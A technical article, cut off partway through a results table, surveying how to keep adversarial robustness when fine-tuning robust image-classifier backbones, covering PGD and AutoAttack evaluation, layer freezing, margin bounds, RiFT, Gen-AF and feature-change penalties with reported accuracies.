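# Keeping adversarial robustness when fine-tuning a robust vision backbone

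## Robust backbones and what fine-tuning changes in them

Adversarial robustness is an image classifier's ability to classify an image correctly after someone has altered it slightly to cause an error. Ordinary neural networks have almost none. The standard remedy is adversarial training, which means training the network on altered images. Because this takes a lot of computation and data, practitioners often do it once, on a large dataset, and reuse the network for other tasks. They usually fine-tune the network, meaning they train it further on the new task, and this can remove its robustness. Since about 2019, researchers have proposed a series of methods to prevent that loss.

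### Adversarial examples and PGD

A classifier gives an image x one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. When it correctly assigns x to class y, an adversarial example for x is another valid image within distance ε of x that it assigns to a class other than y. This is essentially the definition in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020).

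The number ε is the perturbation budget. Most work on fine-tuning measures distance with the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change every pixel value by at most 8. Budgets of 4/255 and 8/255 are typical, and many papers write them as ε = 4 and ε = 8. Some studies instead use the ℓ2 norm, which measures the Euclidean length of the whole change, so their values of ε are not directly comparable with ℓ∞ budgets.

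An attacker who knows the network's weights can find adversarial examples by turning training around. Training adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss L, a number that is high when the answer is wrong. The attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss. The usual procedure is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard:

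$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Each step computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, keeps only its sign, and moves every pixel value by the step size α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. (The "descent" in the name refers to descending the negative of the loss.) PGD-20 is the attack with 20 steps. The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, takes a single step of size ε, so it needs less computation but is a weaker attack. Robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under attack, therefore means little unless the attack and the budget are stated.

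### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues placed the attack inside the training objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum finds the perturbation δ that most increases the loss on an image, and the outer minimum finds weights that keep this worst-case loss small on average over the data D. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images, replaces the originals with the attacked images and takes an ordinary training step. Each step changes the weights, so attacks on the next batch must be computed against the new weights.

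A common variant, TRADES, keeps the clean images in the loss and adds a penalty for any difference between the predictions on clean and attacked versions. As *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a large benchmark of fine-tuning choices, writes it, the loss is

$$L_{CE}(f(x), y) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\right)$$

where f(x) is the vector of predicted class probabilities, L_CE the cross-entropy loss, x′ the attacked image and KL the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The constant β sets the balance between accuracy and stability.

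Adversarial training improves robustness but lowers clean accuracy. *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning* (Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues, 2019) reports both effects on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. A normally trained network classified 95.01% of clean test images correctly and 0.00% under a PGD-20 attack with a budget of 8/255. An adversarially trained network classified 87.25% and 45.84% correctly, respectively. On the harder CIFAR-100, with 100 classes, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 78.84% to 59.87% and raised robust accuracy from zero to 22.76%.

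### Gradient masking and AutoAttack

Any measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, since a stronger attack might succeed where PGD failed. The gap between the two is widest under gradient masking, where a model appears robust because the attack's gradients are uninformative. Croce and Hein describe one way this happens. As the network's confidence in the correct class approaches 100%, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks until computer arithmetic rounds it to zero, leaving PGD without a gradient direction to use. Multiplying all class scores by a large constant has this effect without changing any predictions.

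One result from Shafahi and colleagues seems to be an example of this. They added layers to a backbone that had not been adversarially trained, and trained only those layers on clean CIFAR-100 images. With five added hidden layers, the network's accuracy was 6.61% under PGD-20 but 0.00% under the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, whose loss compares raw class scores and does not saturate in this way.

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to catch such errors without tuning by the user. It combines four attacks, and an image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four fail. Two are forms of PGD that adjust their own step size. One raises the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss that doesn't change when the network's scores are rescaled. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only repeated queries to the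 network, so masking gradients gives no protection against it. On more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%.

The difference between PGD and AutoAttack results also varies with the fine-tuning method, which complicates comparisons. In *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023) adapted a robust network to CIFAR-10 by adversarial training and attacked the resulting models with a budget of 8/255. Updating all weights gave a robust accuracy of 59.12% under PGD-10 and 54.9% under AutoAttack, while training only the final layer gave 37.30% and 26.6%.

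### Robust backbones and the case for reusing them

The backbone is the part of a network that a new task can reuse, up to and including the last hidden layer. Its outputs are called features. The head, usually one linear layer, turns these features into class scores. A robust backbone comes from an adversarially trained network, usually trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Robustness at that scale is modest. Shafahi and colleagues' ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 reached 59.05% accuracy on clean images and about 27% under a PGD-20 attack with a budget of 5/255.

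Few users have to train a robust backbone themselves. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, released a set of convolutional networks trained with various ℓ2 budgets. The ARES 2.0 benchmark provides robust versions of two transformer architectures, ViT and Swin, which Zhao and Bagchi (2025) build on in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*. Salman and colleagues studied clean accuracy on the new task rather than robustness, and found that robust backbones did as well as ordinary ones or better. With a linear head on frozen features, the robust backbones reached 95.50% on CIFAR-10, while the ordinary ones reached 81.29%.

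Repeating adversarial training on the new task takes a lot of compute, and it works badly on a small dataset because robust networks need high capacity and high-capacity networks overfit when there are few images. Shafahi and colleagues tested this on subsets of CIFAR-100 with varying numbers of images per class. With very few images, training a new head on a frozen robust ImageNet backbone, using only clean images, beat adversarial training from scratch on both clean and robust accuracy. It also beat adversarial training that started from the same backbone, although the latter gave more robustness when data were plentiful.

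Hua and colleagues found that adding robustness to an ordinary backbone during fine-tuning fails when most of the backbone stays frozen. On Caltech-256, a dataset of everyday objects, no method that trained only a small set of parameters exceeded 20% accuracy under PGD-10. Using CLIP, a backbone pretrained on a much larger dataset, did not help. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) reports poor results even with small perturbations, and attributes them to the adversarial objective, which hinders adaptation to the task early in training. Scheduling the perturbation budget during training prevented much of the damage.

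A robust backbone helps most when the user can do only a little adversarial training. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* compares 40 backbones, five of them robust, on six small datasets. After 50 epochs (passes through the training data) of adversarial training on all weights, the best of 80 configurations used a convolutional network with ordinary pretraining, and the best robust backbone came ninth. When the training lasted only 5 epochs or updated only the head, robust backbones took the top three places. A user who can do no adversarial training has no real alternative to a robust backbone. When Shafahi and colleagues transferred ordinary backbones between CIFAR datasets using clean images, robust accuracy always ended at 0.00%.

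### The datasets for new tasks

Seven datasets recur as new tasks in this literature, and the CIFAR sets also serve as pretraining data in the smaller experiments.

- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, 50,000 of them for training.
- CIFAR-100 has as many images of the same size, in 100 classes.
- SVHN shows digits from house numbers in Google Street View, with 73,257 for training and 26,032 for testing by the count of John and Behmanush (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*.
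- GTSRB shows German traffic signs of 43 types.
- Caltech-256 has photographs of objects in 256 categories.
- CUB-200 has photographs of 200 bird species, which often differ only in small details.
- Stanford Dogs covers 120 breeds and takes its images from ImageNet, which gives ImageNet backbones an advantage on it.

ImageNet backbones usually take larger images than CIFAR's, so researchers enlarge the CIFAR images first. Hua and colleagues do this inside the network, so the perturbation budget applies to the original pixels.

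### Clean and adversarial fine-tuning

Clean fine-tuning minimises the ordinary loss on unmodified images from the new task. It involves no attacks, so any robust accuracy the network then has must come from the backbone. In *CARTL*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) call this inherited robustness.

Adversarial fine-tuning applies the min-max objective to the new task, starting from the pretrained backbone. The trainer may update all the weights or only some of them, but the attack always runs through the whole network. The resulting robust accuracy combines robustness inherited from the backbone with robustness learned during fine-tuning. Hua and colleagues separated the two by fine-tuning the same robust backbone with and without adversarial training. For a Swin transformer on Caltech-256, adversarial fine-tuning accounted for 99% of the final robustness when they updated all the weights,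 compared with 13% for linear probing, which trains only a linear head.

Relying on the backbone's robustness can work less well than adapting the backbone when the attack is stronger than the one used in pretraining. Hua and colleagues used a backbone adversarially pretrained at 4/255. On Stanford Dogs, under AutoAttack at the same budget, adversarial linear probing scored 73.5%, higher than every other method that started from a random head. At 8/255 it scored 30.9%, behind methods that also adapted parts of the backbone, the best of which reached 36.3%. Hua and colleagues suspect the backbone had little robustness at 8/255 to pass on.

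Fine-tuning a robust network on clean images can remove almost all of its robustness. Shafahi and colleagues fine-tuned a robust CIFAR-100 network on clean CIFAR-10 images, with a penalty on changes to the features set close to zero. The network reached 89.07% clean accuracy but only 0.61% accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255. When they froze the backbone and trained only a new head, clean accuracy was 72.05% and accuracy under the same attack was 17.70%. Researchers call this loss of robustness catastrophic forgetting, and *BIRD* (2025), a paper on transferring behaviour between networks, still treats it as a key obstacle.

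### Weights, batch-normalization statistics and the head

Fine-tuning can undo robustness through the backbone's weights, through the statistics stored in its batch-normalization layers, and through the new head.

The clean loss favours any feature that separates the classes on unmodified images, including features that a tiny perturbation can reverse, and has no term that discourages weights from becoming more sensitive. Each layer can also amplify small differences in its input, and the amplification multiplies across layers, so moderate changes in many layers can have a large combined effect. In the run that ended at 0.61%, Shafahi and colleagues trained only the head for the first half and kept the batch-normalization parameters fixed in the second, so changes to the remaining weights were evidently enough to cause the loss of robustness. *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream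 Tasks?* (Yamada and Otani, 2022) reports a similar loss with non-adversarial corruptions such as noise and blur. After full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, networks made robust to these corruptions on ImageNet were no more robust than an ordinary one.

Batch-normalization layers, which many convolutional networks contain, shift and rescale each channel using a mean and a variance. During training they use the current batch's mean and variance and keep running averages of both, which they use at test time. These averages update without gradients whenever new images pass through the layer in training mode, so a backbone can change even if all its weights are frozen. Later layers then receive inputs on a different scale from the one they were trained on, and where the stored variance has shrunk, the batch-normalization layer amplifies a perturbation along with the rest of the signal. Chen and colleagues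 found that keeping the old statistics preserved more robustness, with some loss of clean accuracy. ViT and Swin use layer normalization, which stores no such averages.

New classes require a new head, which usually starts from random weights. Robust features still shift slightly under attack, and a head that puts large weights on the directions of greatest shift can turn that small change into a wrong answer, even if the whole backbone is frozen. Training the backbone at the same time adds another problem, because the first gradients to reach it have passed through the head's random weights and alter good features before the head has learned to use them. Hua and colleagues found that the head's starting weights strongly affect the final robustness even when the fine-tuning is adversarial.

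## Freezing layers

The simplest way to stop fine-tuning from altering a robust backbone is to freeze all its weights and train only a new linear head. If the head trains on clean images, the user never has to compute an attack, and all the robustness on the new task comes from the backbone. The head can still lose some of that robustness, by an amount that can be found with a short calculation.

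### The bound for a linear head

Write g(x) for the features of an image x, and w_j and b_j for the head's weight vector and bias for class j. The score of class j, also called its logit, is w_j · g(x) + b_j. If the network predicts class y, the gap between the logit of y and that of another class j is

$$m_j(x) = (w_y - w_j)\cdot g(x) + b_y - b_j$$

A perturbation δ moves the features from g(x) to g(x+δ). The biases cancel, so the gap changes by the dot product of w_y − w_j with the shift in the features. A dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), which gives

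$$|m_j(x+\delta) - m_j(x)| \le \|w_y - w_j\|_2\,\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2$$

The prediction cannot change while the right-hand side is smaller than the gap. Dividing by the norm of the weight difference turns this into a condition on the features alone:

$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2 < \min_{j\neq y}\frac{m_j(x)}{\|w_y-w_j\|_2}$$

The right-hand side is the distance in feature space from the image to the nearest decision boundary. If the class across that boundary scores 3 lower than the predicted class, and the two classes' weight vectors differ by a vector of length 1.5, the distance is 3/1.5 = 2. An attack must then shift the features by at least 2 to change the prediction.

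Adversarial pretraining has made the feature shift small, at least for the pretraining images and in the directions that the old head used. Freezing works because it keeps the function g unchanged, so the new head controls only the distance to the boundary. However, the shift may not be small on new kinds of images.

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, proved this condition for heads without biases, along with a second result about the loss. The latter bounds the gap between the average loss on attacked images and the average loss on clean ones. With probability at least 1 − p,

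$$L_{adv} - L \le C_1\,\|W\|\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|\delta\|<\varepsilon}\|g(x_i+\delta)-g(x_i)\|_2 + C_2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/p)}{2n}}$$

The result requires a linear head and a loss that never exceeds C₂ and changes at most C₁ times as fast as the logits. For the cross-entropy loss, C₁ is 2. ‖W‖ is the length of the longest weight vector in the head. The n images must be drawn independently, and they should not be images on which the network trained, because the proof treats the network as fixed. The last term accounts for sampling error and disappears if the result only has to cover a given set of images. The result holds regardless of how the backbone got its weights, but only a frozen backbone lets the user measure the average feature shift before training the head, and without labels. Nern and colleagues call this average the adversarial sensitivity score.

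Both bounds are loose. Nern and colleagues put a linear head on a backbone adversarially trained on CIFAR-100 and tested it on CIFAR-10 with a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255. The attack raised the loss by 0.74, compared with a bound of about 8.6. The network classified 42.2% of the images correctly under attack, but only 13.4% of the images met the condition on the features. Every image that met the condition withstood the attack. This supports the theorem but doesn't certify that those images are robust, because PGD may not find the largest possible shift.

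The loss bound also suggests keeping the head's weights small. When Nern and colleagues penalised large weights, the length of the longest weight vector fell from 4.4 to 2.1, and the rise in loss fell from 0.74 to 0.46. Smaller weights do not necessarily improve robust accuracy, because halving all the weights of a head without biases makes the loss less sensitive without changing any prediction on clean or attacked images. To improve robust accuracy, the head's decision boundaries have to be farther from the images.

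*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, a 2025 paper on fine-tuning robust networks against new kinds of attack, found that the shift in the outputs and the gap between robust and clean loss also rose together in networks whose weights were changing. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* (2026) applies the margin condition to frozen speech networks. Its classifier combines several hidden layers, so the pretraining stabilises all of them, not only the last.

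Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness (almost) without Touching the Pre-Trained Foundation Model?*, bounded the downstream loss by a contrastive loss, which is low when an image and its attacked version have similar features. They also tested an ordinary backbone, a large vision transformer, which they froze and gave a linear head. It reached 91.56% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 2.83% under PGD-10 at 8/255. Placing a small, adversarially trained auto-encoder in front of it to clean up each image lowered clean accuracy to 79.31% and raised PGD-10 accuracy to 47.99%. The same system scored 40.31% under PGD-20 but 66.05% under AutoAttack, which should be the harder test. The AutoAttack run evidently missed many successful attacks, so the method's robust accuracy is at most 40.31%.

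### How much robustness a frozen backbone passes on

To find which part of a network holds its robustness, Shafahi and colleagues divided an adversarially trained Wide-ResNet, a residual network with extra-wide layers, into 17 blocks. They reset the last k blocks to random weights and trained only those blocks, on clean images, for 20,000 steps. They repeated this with increasing k, from the final layer alone to the whole network. They ran the experiment on one network trained on CIFAR-10 and another trained on CIFAR-100, retraining the reset blocks on the network's original dataset.

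Shafahi and colleagues found that retraining only the last layers did not reduce robust accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255. Accuracy rose slightly when they retrained the final fully connected layer and the batch-normalization block before it, but dropped suddenly as they retrained more blocks. They concluded that robustness comes mainly from the features, and that a head trained on clean images can use those features without losing robustness.

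A new task is harder because the features were not learned for its classes. Shafahi and colleagues separated the effect of new classes from that of new images by splitting CIFAR-100 into two sets of 50 classes and adversarially training a backbone on one of them. A new head for the same 50 classes gave 64.96% clean accuracy and 25.16% under PGD-20. A head for the other 50 gave 58.48% and 15.86%. Both sets contain the same kind of photograph, so the change of classes alone lowered robust accuracy by about nine points. The average of the two results was close to that of adversarial training on all 100 classes, but this comparison favors the frozen backbone because choosing among 50 classes is easier than choosing among 100. The variety of the pretraining data also matters. A backbone trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 gave only 41.59% clean and 11.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100.

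ImageNet backbones offer much richer features. Shafahi and colleagues froze a robust ImageNet ResNet-50 and trained a linear head on clean CIFAR-10 images, obtaining 88.33% clean accuracy and 22.66% accuracy under PGD-20 at 5/255. An ordinary ImageNet backbone reached 90.49% and 0.01%, so using the robust backbone lowered clean accuracy by about two points. The robust backbone had about 27% robust accuracy on ImageNet and kept most of it after the transfer. Still, adversarially training the same architecture on CIFAR-10 gave 53.11% accuracy under the same attack. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy was 15.21% with the frozen backbone and 29.54% with adversarial training. The frozen backbones had considerably better clean accuracy than the adversarially trained networks, but with enough data and compute, adversarial training on the target dataset should give roughly twice the robust accuracy.

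That advantage depends on the amount of data. In Shafahi and colleagues' tests on subsets of CIFAR-100, the frozen backbone did best when there were very few images per class. With more images, adversarial fine-tuning gave higher robust accuracy, but never higher clean accuracy. Adversarial training from scratch did worse than adversarial fine-tuning on both measures. Results on small subsets of CIFAR-10 were similar. A linear head on 2,048 features has only about 200,000 weights for 100 classes, so it has less room to overfit than a whole network.

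The frozen backbone also trained about three times faster than adversarial fine-tuning, which used a three-step attack. A one-step attack narrows this gap. Zhao and Bagchi (2025) found one-step attacks stable in adversarial fine-tuning, and in adversarial linear probing even at a perturbation budget of 32/255.

### When frozen features do not suit the new images

The bound isn't useful if the features shift a lot on the new images, which can happen even with a robust backbone. Nern and colleagues compared a frozen backbone with full fine-tuning, training on clean images in both cases. The three new tasks were CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and Intel Image (larger photographs of six kinds of scene). They tested the CIFAR-100 backbone with PGD attacks at 8/255 and the ImageNet backbone with attacks at only 1/255, so robust accuracies can be compared within each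 backbone but not between the two. The sensitivity score in the table was measured before fine-tuning.

| Backbone | New task | Sensitivity score | Frozen, clean / robust (%) | Full fine-tuning, clean / robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 70.9 / 42.2 | 94.2 / 3.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 84.0 / 56.2 | 95.1 / 40.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 1.05 | 78.5 / 56.8 | 90.1 / 7.5 |
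| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92.4 / 15.8 | 98.6 / 38.4 |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 87.2 / 0.0 | 95.7 / 63.5 |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 2.7 | 91.2 / 85.3 | 93.9 / 85.8 |

With the CIFAR-100 backbone, freezing preserved far more robustness than full fine-tuning, as expected, but clean accuracy was 11 to 23 points lower. Full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 raised the sensitivity score from 0.98 to 8.93, so the same attack moved the features about nine times as far.

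For the ImageNet backbone, full fine-tuning was better than freezing on every measure. Nern and colleagues attribute this to the low resolution of CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. Enlarging these images to 256 × 256 pixels produces blocks of constant colour, unlike anything in ImageNet. The backbone's sensitivity score was 1.27 on ImageNet, compared with 15.7 on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST, so it had little robustness to preserve on those two datasets. On Intel Image, which needs less enlarging, the score was 2.7 and the frozen backbone did almost as well as the fine-tuned one.

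This seems to conflict with the result of Shafahi and colleagues, whose frozen ImageNet backbone kept 22.66% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget five times as large. The backbones differ, but it may matter more whether the attack perturbs the images before or after they are enlarged. Nern and colleagues appear to have perturbed the enlarged images, which gives the attacker 64 times as many pixel values to change as the original image and allows fine patterns that a 32 × 32 image cannot contain. If Shafahi and colleagues perturbed the images before enlarging them, their attacker had much less freedom.

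The sensitivity score is easy to compute because it needs only unlabelled images from the new task and an attack on the features. If the score is close to its value on the pretraining data, a frozen backbone will probably pass on much of its robustness. If it is ten times higher, as here, there is little robustness for freezing to preserve. The score did not predict how much robustness would survive full fine-tuning, which changes the features.

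### Retraining the last few blocks

Freezing the early layers and retraining the rest gives a range of options between a frozen backbone and full fine-tuning. To test these options when the task changes, Chen and colleagues adversarially trained a Wide-ResNet 34-10 on CIFAR-100, copied its weights, and fine-tuned the last k blocks on clean CIFAR-10 images. The attack was PGD-100 at 8/255.

| Blocks retrained | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Robust as a share of clean (%) |
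|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83.22 | 25.23 | 30 |
| 6 | 86.92 | 25.38 | 29 |
| 8 | 90.82 | 18.54 | 20 |

When Chen and colleagues retrained only the final layer, clean and robust accuracy were both lower than when they retrained a few blocks. As they retrained more blocks, clean accuracy kept rising, while robust accuracy rose, levelled off between four and six blocks, and then collapsed. Almost no robust accuracy was left when they retrained the whole network.

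Chen and colleagues attribute the initial rise in robust accuracy to higher clean accuracy. An image that the network misclassifies without any attack cannot count as robust, so a poorly fitted head limits robust accuracy. The last column supports this explanation for the step from four to six blocks. The network classified more clean images correctly, although a slightly smaller share of those survived the attack. From six blocks to eight, that share fell by much more than clean accuracy rose.

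In the 17-block experiment of Shafahi and colleagues, by contrast, robust accuracy could hardly rise. That experiment stayed on the source dataset, where the frozen features already separated the classes well, so a new final layer could recover nearly all the original accuracy, and retraining further blocks could only put robustness at risk. On a new dataset, the last blocks still contain features specialised for the old classes, so adapting them helps. Shafahi and colleagues also reset the retrained blocks to random values, whereas Chen and colleagues started from the robust weights, which probably delays the collapse.

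The best number of blocks to retrain depends on the task. With six blocks retrained, the same CIFAR-100 architecture kept 30.25% robust accuracy on the traffic signs of GTSRB but 17.64% on the house numbers of SVHN. A smaller network transferred from CIFAR-10 to SVHN had 14.16% robust accuracy with five retrained blocks and 11.52% with six, while clean accuracy rose from 92.10% to 94.86%. Chen and colleagues left the search for the best number to future work. A user can try several values and attack a held-out set each time. This takes much less compute than adversarial training because the attacks run only at evaluation. Chen and colleagues' full method, CARTL, adds constraints on the features and weights that allow more blocks to be retrained before robustness collapses.

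### Deeper heads

Another way to gain capacity is to leave the backbone frozen and add more layers on top of it. Shafahi and colleagues tried this because the linear head on their robust ImageNet backbone was too simple to fit the CIFAR-100 training images completely, reaching only 88.84% accuracy on them. They replaced the linear head with networks of up to five hidden layers, each with 2,048 neurons.

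A head with one hidden layer fit the training images perfectly, but accuracy on test images did not improve. More layers sometimes reduced test accuracy slightly through overfitting. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, and batch normalization recovered a little of that loss. The linear head's limited capacity therefore did not explain the limit on clean accuracy.

Measured robust accuracy under PGD-20 rose with the depth of the head, even on an ordinary backbone, which has no robustness to pass on. On that backbone, it was 0.00% with a linear head and 0.03%, 0.09%, 0.31% and 6.61% with one, two, three and five hidden layers. This increase came from gradient masking, as the Carlini–Wagner attack reduced the 6.61% to 0.00%. Models with the robust backbone remained robust under the same attack, whatever the number of hidden layers.

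The linear bound does not cover these heads, but a similar bound holds if the norm of the weight difference is replaced with the largest factor by which the head can amplify a feature shift. For a stack of layers, that factor is at most the product of the layers' own factors, so the guarantee usually weakens with every layer added. In these experiments, the extra layers did not measurably harm a robust backbone, but they helped little and made PGD results less trustworthy. Anyone who uses a deep head should test it with AutoAttack, or at least with a loss that does not saturate.

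### Choosing layers by measured sensitivity

Freezing by depth assumes that the early layers are the ones that need protecting, and some evidence from vision transformers supports this. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) describes an experiment that cancelled the effects of an attack in selected layers. Cancelling them in the first layer alone restored high accuracy, while cancelling them only in the last layers left accuracy near zero. A perturbation that gets past the early layers therefore appears hard to remove later. But this does not show that every early layer matters equally, or that the late layers are safe to change.

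Robust critical fine-tuning (RiFT) measures each layer instead. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, define the robust criticality of layer i as the largest increase in robust loss that a limited change to its weights can cause:

$$\mathrm{MRC}_i = \max_{\|\Delta\theta_i\|\le\gamma\|\theta_i\|} R(\theta+\Delta\theta_i) - R(\theta)$$

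Here R is the loss on attacked images, θ_i is the weights of layer i, and all other layers stay fixed. Zhu and colleagues set γ to 0.1, so a layer's weights can change by up to a tenth of their norm. Scaling the limit to each layer's norm makes layers of different sizes comparable.

Computing this exactly would require a new attack on the images after every change to the weights. Zhu and colleagues attack the training images once with PGD-10 and keep the results. For each layer in turn, they then adjust the weights to raise the loss on those images, shrinking the change whenever it exceeds the limit. RiFT uses the scores as follows:

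1. Choose the layer with the lowest criticality and freeze all the others.
2. Fine-tune that layer on clean images, for ten epochs in their experiments.
3. Move along the straight line between the original weights and the fine-tuned ones, and pick the point with the highest clean accuracy whose robust accuracy is at most 0.1 points below the original.

In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, robustness was much more sensitive to small changes in some layers than in others. The most damaging small change to one layer in the second of the network's four stages raised the robust loss by 0.09 and lowered robust accuracy by 2.86 points. For a layer in the last stage, the loss rose by 12.94 and robust accuracy fell by 53.03 points, to almost zero. A rule based on depth would have retrained the last stage first.

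RiFT raised the clean accuracy of this network from 81.46% to 83.44%, while robust accuracy under PGD-10 at 8/255 went from 53.63% to 53.65%. Across three architectures, clean accuracy rose by an average of 1.2 points on CIFAR-10, 2.0 on CIFAR-100 and 1.9 on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced, 200-class version of ImageNet. Robust accuracy stayed nearly constant partly because of the rule for picking the final weights, so RiFT is better judged by its gain in clean accuracy.

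The benefit of choosing the right layer is less clear. Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned other parts of the same ResNet-18:

| Layers fine-tuned | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Least critical layer | 83.44 | 53.65 |
| Two least critical layers | 83.41 | 52.47 |
| Five least critical layers | 83.70 | 52.35 |
| Most critical layer | 83.36 | 52.48 |
| Final layer | 83.35 | 52.75 |
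| All layers | 83.56 | 52.66 |

Fine-tuning only the least critical layer gave about one point higher robust accuracy than the other choices. But every other result is more than 0.1 points below the original 53.63%, so the limit in step 3 cannot have applied to them, and some of the difference may come from that step rather than from the choice of layer. The advantage also disappeared when a second layer was fine-tuned too. Zhu and colleagues explain that each layer's score assumes all other layers stay fixed, so low scores for two layers are weak evidence about the effect of changing both.

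RiFT is also a limited guide to transfer because Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned each network on clean images from its original training dataset. Even fine-tuning all the layers lowered robust accuracy by only one point, whereas it removed nearly all robust accuracy in the transfers described above. Fine-tuning a single layer in the second stage can refine an existing classifier, but it probably can't adapt a network to new classes. That usually requires changing the late layers, however sensitive they are.

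*Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to new tasks. Its method, Gen-AF, starts from ordinary backbones pretrained without labels, so all the robustness has to come from fine-tuning. Gen-AF first adversarially fine-tunes the whole network, using a learning rate 50 times smaller for the backbone than for the head and a penalty that preserves the relations between images in feature space. It then scores each layer much as RiFT does, freezes the most sensitive 80%, and retrains the other 20% on clean images.

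In one test, Zhou and colleagues moved a backbone from CIFAR-10 to STL10, another ten-class set of photographs. After adversarial fine-tuning, it had 77.84% clean and 75.92% robust accuracy. Retraining the least sensitive layers raised these to 82.14% and 77.49%. When they retrained a larger share of the layers, clean accuracy rose further but robust accuracy tended to fall.

These robust accuracies are not comparable with the others in this section because the attacks in this study are far weaker than PGD. The attacker knows the public backbone but not the fine-tuned network, and uses one perturbation for all images, with a budget of 10/255. PGD fits a separate perturbation to each image and to the exact network under attack. In another test on STL10, one of these universal attacks lowered Gen-AF's accuracy only from 68.69% to 68.65%. The experiments show that retraining insensitive layers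 on clean images can preserve resistance to weak, general attacks. It is still unknown whether it preserves resistance to PGD on a new task.

Work from 2026 also aims to recover clean accuracy without giving up robustness. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) also assumes an attacker who works from the public backbone. It sets a stricter target than Gen-AF, with no loss of clean accuracy and a single tuned backbone that stays robust across many tasks. *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (2026) reports that early layers become robust at first during ordinary training but lose this robustness later. It proposes stabilising these layers early on and moving weights back towards earlier values. That work focuses on natural corruptions such as noise and blur, so it provides only indirect evidence about adversarial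 attacks.

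## Penalties on changes to features and weights

Freezing a layer prevents every change to it, including changes that would help on the new task. A penalty instead lets all the layers train, but adds a term to the loss that grows as the network moves away from the robust backbone. The term can measure changes in the features or the weights, and a constant λ sets the trade-off between limiting those changes and improving accuracy on the new task.

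### The learning-without-forgetting penalty

The best-known penalty of this kind comes from learning without forgetting (LwF), a method for teaching a network new tasks while it keeps its old ones. The original version compares the network's class scores with its earlier ones. Shafahi and colleagues compared features instead, because their experiments had traced robustness to the features. Write g₀(x) for the features that the original robust backbone computes for a clean image x, and g(x) for the features of the network during fine-tuning. The loss is

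$$L_{CE}(f(x),y)+\lambda\,\|g(x)-g_0(x)\|_2$$

With λ at zero this is plain full fine-tuning, and with a very large λ it comes close to freezing the backbone. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run every training image of the new task through the robust backbone once and store the features.
2. Train only the new head for 10,000 steps, with batches of 128 images.
3. Train all the weights for another 10,000 steps with the penalty, keeping the batch-normalization parameters fixed.

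Storing the features avoids a second pass through the original backbone at every step. It also rules out data augmentation, because a randomly altered copy of an image has different features from the stored ones. Shafahi and colleagues measured an average distance of about 5.5 between the two sets of features, which they considered too large to ignore. No step involves an attack, so the method takes about as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning.

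They transferred a robust Wide-ResNet from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 with six values of λ and attacked the results with PGD-20 at 8/255.

| λ | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Robust as a share of clean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 89.07 | 0.61 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 86.15 | 4.70 | 5 |
| 0.0025 | 81.90 | 15.42 | 19 |
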